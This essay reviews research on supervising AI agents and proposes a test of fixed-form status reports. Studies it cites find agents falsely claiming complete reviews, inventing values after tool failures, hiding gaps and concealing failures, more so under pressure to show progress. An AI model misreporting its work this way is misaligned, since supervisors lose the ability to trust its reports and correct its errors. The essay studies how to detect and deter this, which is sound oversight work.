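When a pilot reports level at 12,000 feet, the controller can check this against the altitude on the display. A supervisor who reads an AI agent's report that "all 40 files reviewed" has no similar check unless someone has set one up, and such claims are often false.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. They checked the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had read, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared there. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't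 disclose the gap.

The table gives the results for six of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |

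Grok-4.6 made few explicit false claims, but it left most of its gaps unmentioned, even though the prompts asked every agent to explain how it scoped its review. It would therefore be a poor choice for a system that relies on agents to report their own deviations.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read at least part of every file. When the researchers required six of the models to pass work to subagents, more reviews covered every file, but the agents still described half of the incomplete reviews as complete.

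These rates come from demanding jobs, which Smyth and colleagues made large and spread out partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A supervisor would also want to know what share of success claims are false. In this test, 409 runs falsely claimed a complete review and at most 366 could have truthfully claimed one, so more than half of such claims were false.

The risk looks much smaller in routine customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and telephone service, with agents from eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of these they claimed to have succeeded, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. The share of failures presented as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If the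 agents also announced success in all 8,146 tasks they completed, about 7 percent of their success claims were false.

Yang and colleagues studied real coding sessions instead. They checked 435 work reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent). Many of these reports described real progress. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. For example, one agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had pushed its changes to a different branch from the one the pull request used.

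Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and the researchers caution that the 37 percent figure applies only to their sample.

Two less detailed studies suggest that the problem is widespread. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of agent failures, and in 679 of them (10.3 percent), an agent misreported what it had done. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents broken tools, missing files and similar obstacles, and found that all of them concealed failures at least some of the time.

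*DecepEval* (2026) found that agents misreported more often when their instructions pushed them to show progress. In one case, the instructions warned that an honest report would lower the agent's score. A supervisor who tells agents that everything must be "completed" by five o'clock may get more false reports of completion.

### A field that makes failure easy to report

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a fixed status field. The experiment asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and had the tool return nothing usable. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 14.1 percent of 688 cases, usually by inventing a value or passing on a corrupted one.

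The researchers then required the model to begin each answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and explained when to use "FAILED". Dishonest answers fell to 0.87 percent. When the model was told to verify the tool's output but was not given a named failure state, the rate was between 4.5 and 6.5 percent, depending on the wording. An approved way to report failure seems to have mattered more than an instruction to check.

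This is good evidence for putting "failed" and "not checked" on the form. But the tool failed in every case, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly, and the experiment couldn't measure how often the added line would cause false alarms when tools work. The effect also varied with the surrounding prompt. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the line cut dishonest answers from 28 percent to 6 percent, which is still high for reports a supervisor has to rely on.

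The status returned by the tool made an even bigger difference. Under the ordinary prompt, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool returned an explicit error, but gave one 45 percent of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Developers can therefore prevent many false reports by making their tools return an error whenever the result is unusable.

### Checking a claim against something the agent did not write

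An agent's entry in a state field can be worthless if nothing constrains it. In a second set of tests, on everyday apps, Advani had to exclude two of four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Wherever possible, software should fill in the form instead. It can copy test results, list the files the agent changed and add up the time spent. It could also use Smyth and colleagues' method during ordinary work, and put "files read: 31 of 40" beside the agent's summary of its review.

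OpenAI's coding agent Codex already cites terminal logs and test output as evidence of its work, according to *Agents Need Supervision Surfaces*. Such evidence helps only if it supports the specific claim. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. Software can catch this kind of error by comparing the version tested with the version delivered.

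A genuine record can also fail to support the claim. One agent reported "All clean" after a tool had checked 236 files, but the agent had filtered out everything except the summary line. That line showed that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. The evidence field should therefore link to the full output.

When no simple rule can check a claim, a second AI system could read the records. Advani tried this with five models and several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones in the customer service conversations. Confident wording swayed their judgments. A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples, scored about 0.83. If people reviewed the tenth of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, but half of the conversations they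 reviewed would be false alarms.

Yang and colleagues got better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. When they only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent of them. When they had it check each claim in the report against the records, using their list of common problems, it caught 87 percent, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Advani's models were older and had to judge whether a whole task had succeeded, so the two studies don't really conflict. But Yang and colleagues' detector and their annotations may share some mistakes, which would make the detector seem more accurate than it is.

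The surest way to check that a task is complete is to look at the outcome. For the invoice bug, this means opening an invoice issued at 8 a.m. in Sydney and reading the date. A supervisor can't do this for every task, and random checks miss most false reports. If agents report 20 tasks complete each day and 7 percent of those reports are false, there will be about seven false reports in a five-day week. Inspecting one task in ten would catch fewer than one of them on average. Random checks are a good way to estimate how often an agent's reports are false, but tasks that could do serious harm need a check every time.

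Agents may also be less likely to report a failure as a success if someone else can check the result. In Advani's telephone service tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the agent's action had worked, and agents presented only 3 percent of their failures as successes. In the airline and shop tasks, where the customer could not check, they presented just under half of their failures as successes. The telephone tasks were the only set in which the customer could check, and they also differed in other ways, so the customer's access may not fully explain the difference.

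### Whether structured reports help the people who read them

Hospitals have more experience with standard reports than software teams do. I-PASS is a form for handing patients over at the end of a shift. It covers illness severity, a patient summary, the actions to take, and what might go wrong and how to respond. It ends with a synthesis, in which the receiving doctor restates the main points, much like a pilot's readback.

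Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that in their study medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm to patients by 30 percent. But *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the form as part of a bundle of measures that included training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the form.

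In a later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handovers of surgical patients. Eight of nine handover elements had improved 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and several complications did not differ significantly. Doctors can evidently learn and keep using a standard handover format, but the benefit to patients is harder to detect.

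Building the form into software also helps. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. The form should be even easier to enforce with agents, because software can reject a report with an empty field. But I-PASS mainly helps honest people remember what to pass on, and it was not designed to catch false reports, such as a report of an examination that never took place.

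The closest evidence for agents comes from dashboards, which collect reports from several agents on one screen. Long and colleagues describe a six-week trial in which people used three research agents at once. The amount of information overwhelmed the participants, so the researchers sorted the agents' records into categories.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which combines a planning tool, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that highlights agents waiting for input. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With ParallelPilot, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that keeping track took less effort and that they switched between agents less, and 14 of them preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup. The study didn't test the dashboard separately,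 so the planning tool may account for much of the improvement.

However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful when they stepped in to redirect an agent. They could see which agent needed them but still had to find out what it had done to the code. Long and colleagues suggest giving supervisors a quick way to get from the overview back to the details of the work. In a status report, each entry in the evidence field could link directly to the test result or changed file behind it. Some supervisors will still ignore the evidence. In an earlier study that Long and colleagues cite, more than half of the developers who were explicitly warned about malicious code accepted it anyway.

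## Testing whether standard forms let one person supervise more agents

Robot researchers call the number of robots one person can run at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to measure how much of a user's attention each robot takes. The usual formula is:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person then needs to restore its performance. If an AI agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle *NT*/*IT* + 1 = 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. The 1 counts the agent the supervisor is attending to while the other four work.

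Five agents is an upper limit, based on the controller's time budget at a load of 100 percent. The supervisor would be busy every minute, and this would work only if no two agents needed help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the same supervisor could run three agents, with a little time to spare.

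In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a variant of the formula that replaces neglect time with the time a robot stays active after a command. Eight people each ran eight races in which they steered simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. They had 18 robots, far more than they could use. The controls were always the same, but some robots stopped at the first obstacle while others could plan a way round it. Participants kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest robots moving at once, and 5.11 of the best. The calculated effort per interaction hardly differed, so nearly all the gain came from the robots' ability to work alone for longer.

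The interface had a smaller effect. When participants had to scroll on a smaller display, the calculated effort rose by 25 to 46 percent, and fan-out for the best robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part. If that is also true of AI agents, using a fixed list to write instructions faster will save little time. Standard status reports could save more, because they can help a supervisor choose an agent and recall its task.

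### Problems that wait for attention

An agent that needs help may have to wait while the supervisor deals with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added a waiting time, *WT*, to the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

In the example, an average wait of five minutes would cut the limit from five agents to three.

They measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve operators, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Each operator did one half-hour session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Once an operator had selected a drone in trouble, giving it a solution took 81.5 seconds on average. Drones waited an average of 35.0 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not realised they needed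 help.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the total delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits in the formula lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the operators' software. The 36 percent drop was for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators whose version recommended schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and left other problems waiting.

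These results suggest that a status report should above all help the supervisor notice trouble. Halving the time that problems went unnoticed would have removed about a third of the total delay, compared with 14 to 18 percent from halving everything else.

The experiment also made a comparison similar to one between free-form and standard reports. One group saw the drones' schedules in a text table, and another saw the same information as a coloured timeline. The timeline did not significantly reduce the time operators took to deal with a problem. But only three people used each version of the software, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement.

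### How much standard forms could add

Suppose a supervisor has *B* minutes available and each agent takes *c* minutes of attention, so the supervisor can handle *B/c* agents. Standard forms affect a share *f* of that attention and cut that share by a fraction *r*. Each agent then takes *c*(1 − *f·r*) minutes, and capacity rises by this factor:

$$\frac{1}{1 - f \cdot r}$$

The table's illustrative value, *r* = 0.4, matches the largest cut in radio communications reported for Atlanta's published routes, but forms for agents may save much less.

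| Share of attention affected (*f*) | Attention still needed per agent | Gain in capacity | A supervisor of four agents could now run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 68% | 47% | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 9% | 4.3 |

A low *f* limits the gain, however good the forms are. If the forms affect a fifth of the supervisor's attention, even eliminating that fifth would let one person supervise only 25 percent more agents.

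The formula measures how much work a supervisor can get through, which rises slightly more than the number of agents running at once. In the five-agent example, cutting each interaction from five minutes to four lets the supervisor handle 15 requests an hour instead of 12, or 25 percent more. Fan-out rises only 20 percent, from five agents to six, because each agent gets back to work sooner and so needs help again sooner.

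The calculation also assumes that the supervisor checks the work as carefully as before, that the other demands on the supervisor's attention stay the same, and that each agent needs no more attention when there are more agents. The last assumption is doubtful. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot so that people could run more of them, the average number in motion rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and the calculated effort per interaction rose by 39 percent. They attributed this to the extra monitoring and switching between robots. Coding agents that edit the same files would also create conflicts, and the number of conflicts can grow faster than the number of agents, as it does among aircraft in a sector.

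### Where a supervisor's time goes

To find *f*, a team would have to know how many minutes its supervisors spend on instructions, status reports, reviews and corrections. The studies below mostly count reviews and interventions rather than timing them, so they can show which kinds of work are growing but not the value of *f*.

The most detailed evidence on reviews comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

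| Measure | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests. But the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

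Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal. They also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on the code.

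Corrections are common too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention could be a one-line reminder or an hour of redesign, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took.

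OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio doesn't mean that each researcher can supervise three agents, because it combines heavy users with people who hardly use agents, and because an agent can keep running after its supervisor has gone home.

The number of agents people run is a poor guide to how many they can supervise, because they can run more by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI. For developers who operated fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests,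 so some of the gap has other causes. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most of the open-source pull requests people made with AI also closed without an explicit review.

Practitioners often put their limit at about four agents. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) gives his own ceiling as three to four and cites the developer Simon Willison's remark that running four wears him out by 11 a.m. Of the 14 experienced developers that Long and colleagues interviewed, eight usually ran three sessions at once, though one had handed small, isolated problems to 20. These are reports of what people find comfortable, and none measured how many errors got through at three agents or at six.

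Osmani gives enough detail for a rough guess at *f*. For a two-hour session with three agents, he picks tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each, for a total of 90 minutes. If he reviews during the session, review takes 75 percent of his time. If he supervises for the full two hours and reviews afterwards, it takes 43 percent. That leaves between 25 and 57 percent for everything else. If forms cut that remaining time by 40 percent and left review time unchanged, he could handle 11 to 30 percent more work. This estimate is rough because it rests on one person's planning rule, and forms that link each claim to its evidence might also speed up review.

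In Long and colleagues' trial of the ParallelPilot dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose 41 percent, from 2.31 to 3.25. If attention limited the developers, each agent took about 29 percent less of it. The trial probably had a high *f*, because the tasks did not require anyone to review or merge code, so most of the work was planning and monitoring, which the tool was built to help with. A team that reviews what its agents produce would probably see a smaller gain.

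### A test that a team could run

A team could have the same people supervise the same kinds of agent twice, once with free-form reports and once with fixed ones. Half of the supervisors would start with free-form reports and half with fixed ones. The team would split the tasks into two sets of similar difficulty, so that nobody sees a task twice, and use each set with both formats, but for different supervisors. All the work would take place in an isolated copy of the team's software.

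Both kinds of report should contain the same facts. If the form gives the version tested and the paragraph leaves it out, supervisors may do better with the form because of the extra information rather than the layout. To compare the form with current practice as well, a team can add a third set of sessions in which agents report as they normally do.

The test also has to vary the number of agents. Olsen and Wood describe giving people more and more robots until the amount of finished work stops rising. Testing two, four, six and eight agents in two formats would take eight sessions per person. Going as high as eight is still worthwhile if the team can manage that many sessions, because flexible commands helped people with four robots in the RoboFlag experiments but not with eight. A shorter version would use only the team's normal number of agents and 50 percent more, which takes four sessions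 per person.

Olsen and Wood also found that participants had no use for more robots when little of a maze was left to search, so a team needs enough tasks to keep every agent busy. Some participants took their money without really trying, until the researchers turned the sessions into races with prizes. Prizes for speed would ruin a test of supervision, because the quickest way to win is to approve everything. The prize should go to whoever finishes the largest amount of sound work, with a heavy deduction for each fault they approve.

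The team then plants faults of several kinds in the agents' work.

| Planted fault | Where the supervisor could notice it |
|---|---|
| The agent says all tests passed, but it ran them on an earlier version | In the evidence field |
| The agent has edited a file outside the approved plan | In the departure field, if software fills it in |
| The agent has stopped without saying so | In a missing heartbeat |
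| The code passes every test but charges some customers twice | Only in the code itself |

The last kind, the double charge, matters because no field on the form will reveal it. If fixed reports help supervisors catch the other three kinds but make them miss more double charges, the supervisors have started checking the form instead of the work.

The tasks should also include correct work that looks odd, such as an unusual fix. Otherwise a supervisor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

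Choosing faults of the right difficulty will take some trial runs. In a study that Long and colleagues cite, 94 percent of the developers failed to notice malicious code that a coding agent had inserted. With faults that hard, supervisors would score close to zero with both formats, and a team could not tell which was better. Faults can also be too frequent, since supervisors who meet one in every fifth task will be more alert than they are at work. A team can make faults rarer only by running longer sessions or recruiting more people.

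### Telling a real gain from faster approval

In each session, the team would measure:

- the share of planted faults that the supervisor caught
- the time from when each fault became visible to when the supervisor acted
- the number of faulty tasks approved and sound tasks rejected
- the amount of sound work finished

If the team averages the time to notice over only the faults that supervisors caught, a format with which they quickly catch a few obvious faults will look better than one with which they also catch hard faults, but slowly. The team can avoid this by reporting how many faults supervisors had caught after five minutes, ten minutes and so on.

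The results below are invented, with a fault in one task out of five. The last two columns each compare six agents using fixed-form reports with the team's usual four agents using free-form reports.

| | Free-form reports, four agents | Fixed reports, six agents: real gain | Fixed reports, six agents: faster approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Sound tasks approved | 32 | 48 | 48 |
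| Faults caught | 6 of 8 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Faulty tasks approved | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Faults caught within ten minutes | 5 of 8 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Finished work rises by half in both cases, so a team that counted only finished work could not tell them apart. The company that He and colleagues studied had this problem because its target counted merged pull requests. The share of faults that supervisors catch does differ, staying at 75 percent when the gain is real and falling to 33 percent in the other case.

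Even when the gain is real, three faults get through instead of two, because there is more work to check. That may be acceptable for wording on a web page but not for payments. A team that can't accept any increase would need its supervisors to catch at least 10 of the 12 faults.

The comparison also needs sessions in which supervisors handle six agents using free-form reports. If they catch 75 percent of faults in those sessions too, they already had time for six agents and the forms did not help.

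A small test can easily miss a fall in the share of faults caught, so faster approval looks like a real gain. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent, a team needs roughly 90 planted faults for each combination of format and number of agents. At eight faults a session, that takes about a dozen supervisors, and probably more, because results from the same person tend to be similar. If a team of four finds "no significant difference" in faults caught, it may have had too few faults to detect one. The team should decide beforehand how large a fall it would accept, and claim a gain only if the results rule out a larger one.

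The team could make its own estimate of *f* from screen recordings of the same sessions, which would show how long supervisors spent on instructions, reports, reviews and corrections. The estimate will be rough, because a supervisor looking at one agent's code may be thinking about another agent. But the team could work out *f* and *r* from the sessions with few agents, use them to predict how many agents one person can supervise, and compare that with the number at which supervisors actually start to miss more faults. If the formula predicts five agents and supervisors start to miss more faults at four, something the formula leaves out, such as switching between tasks or noticing trouble late, is setting the limit.
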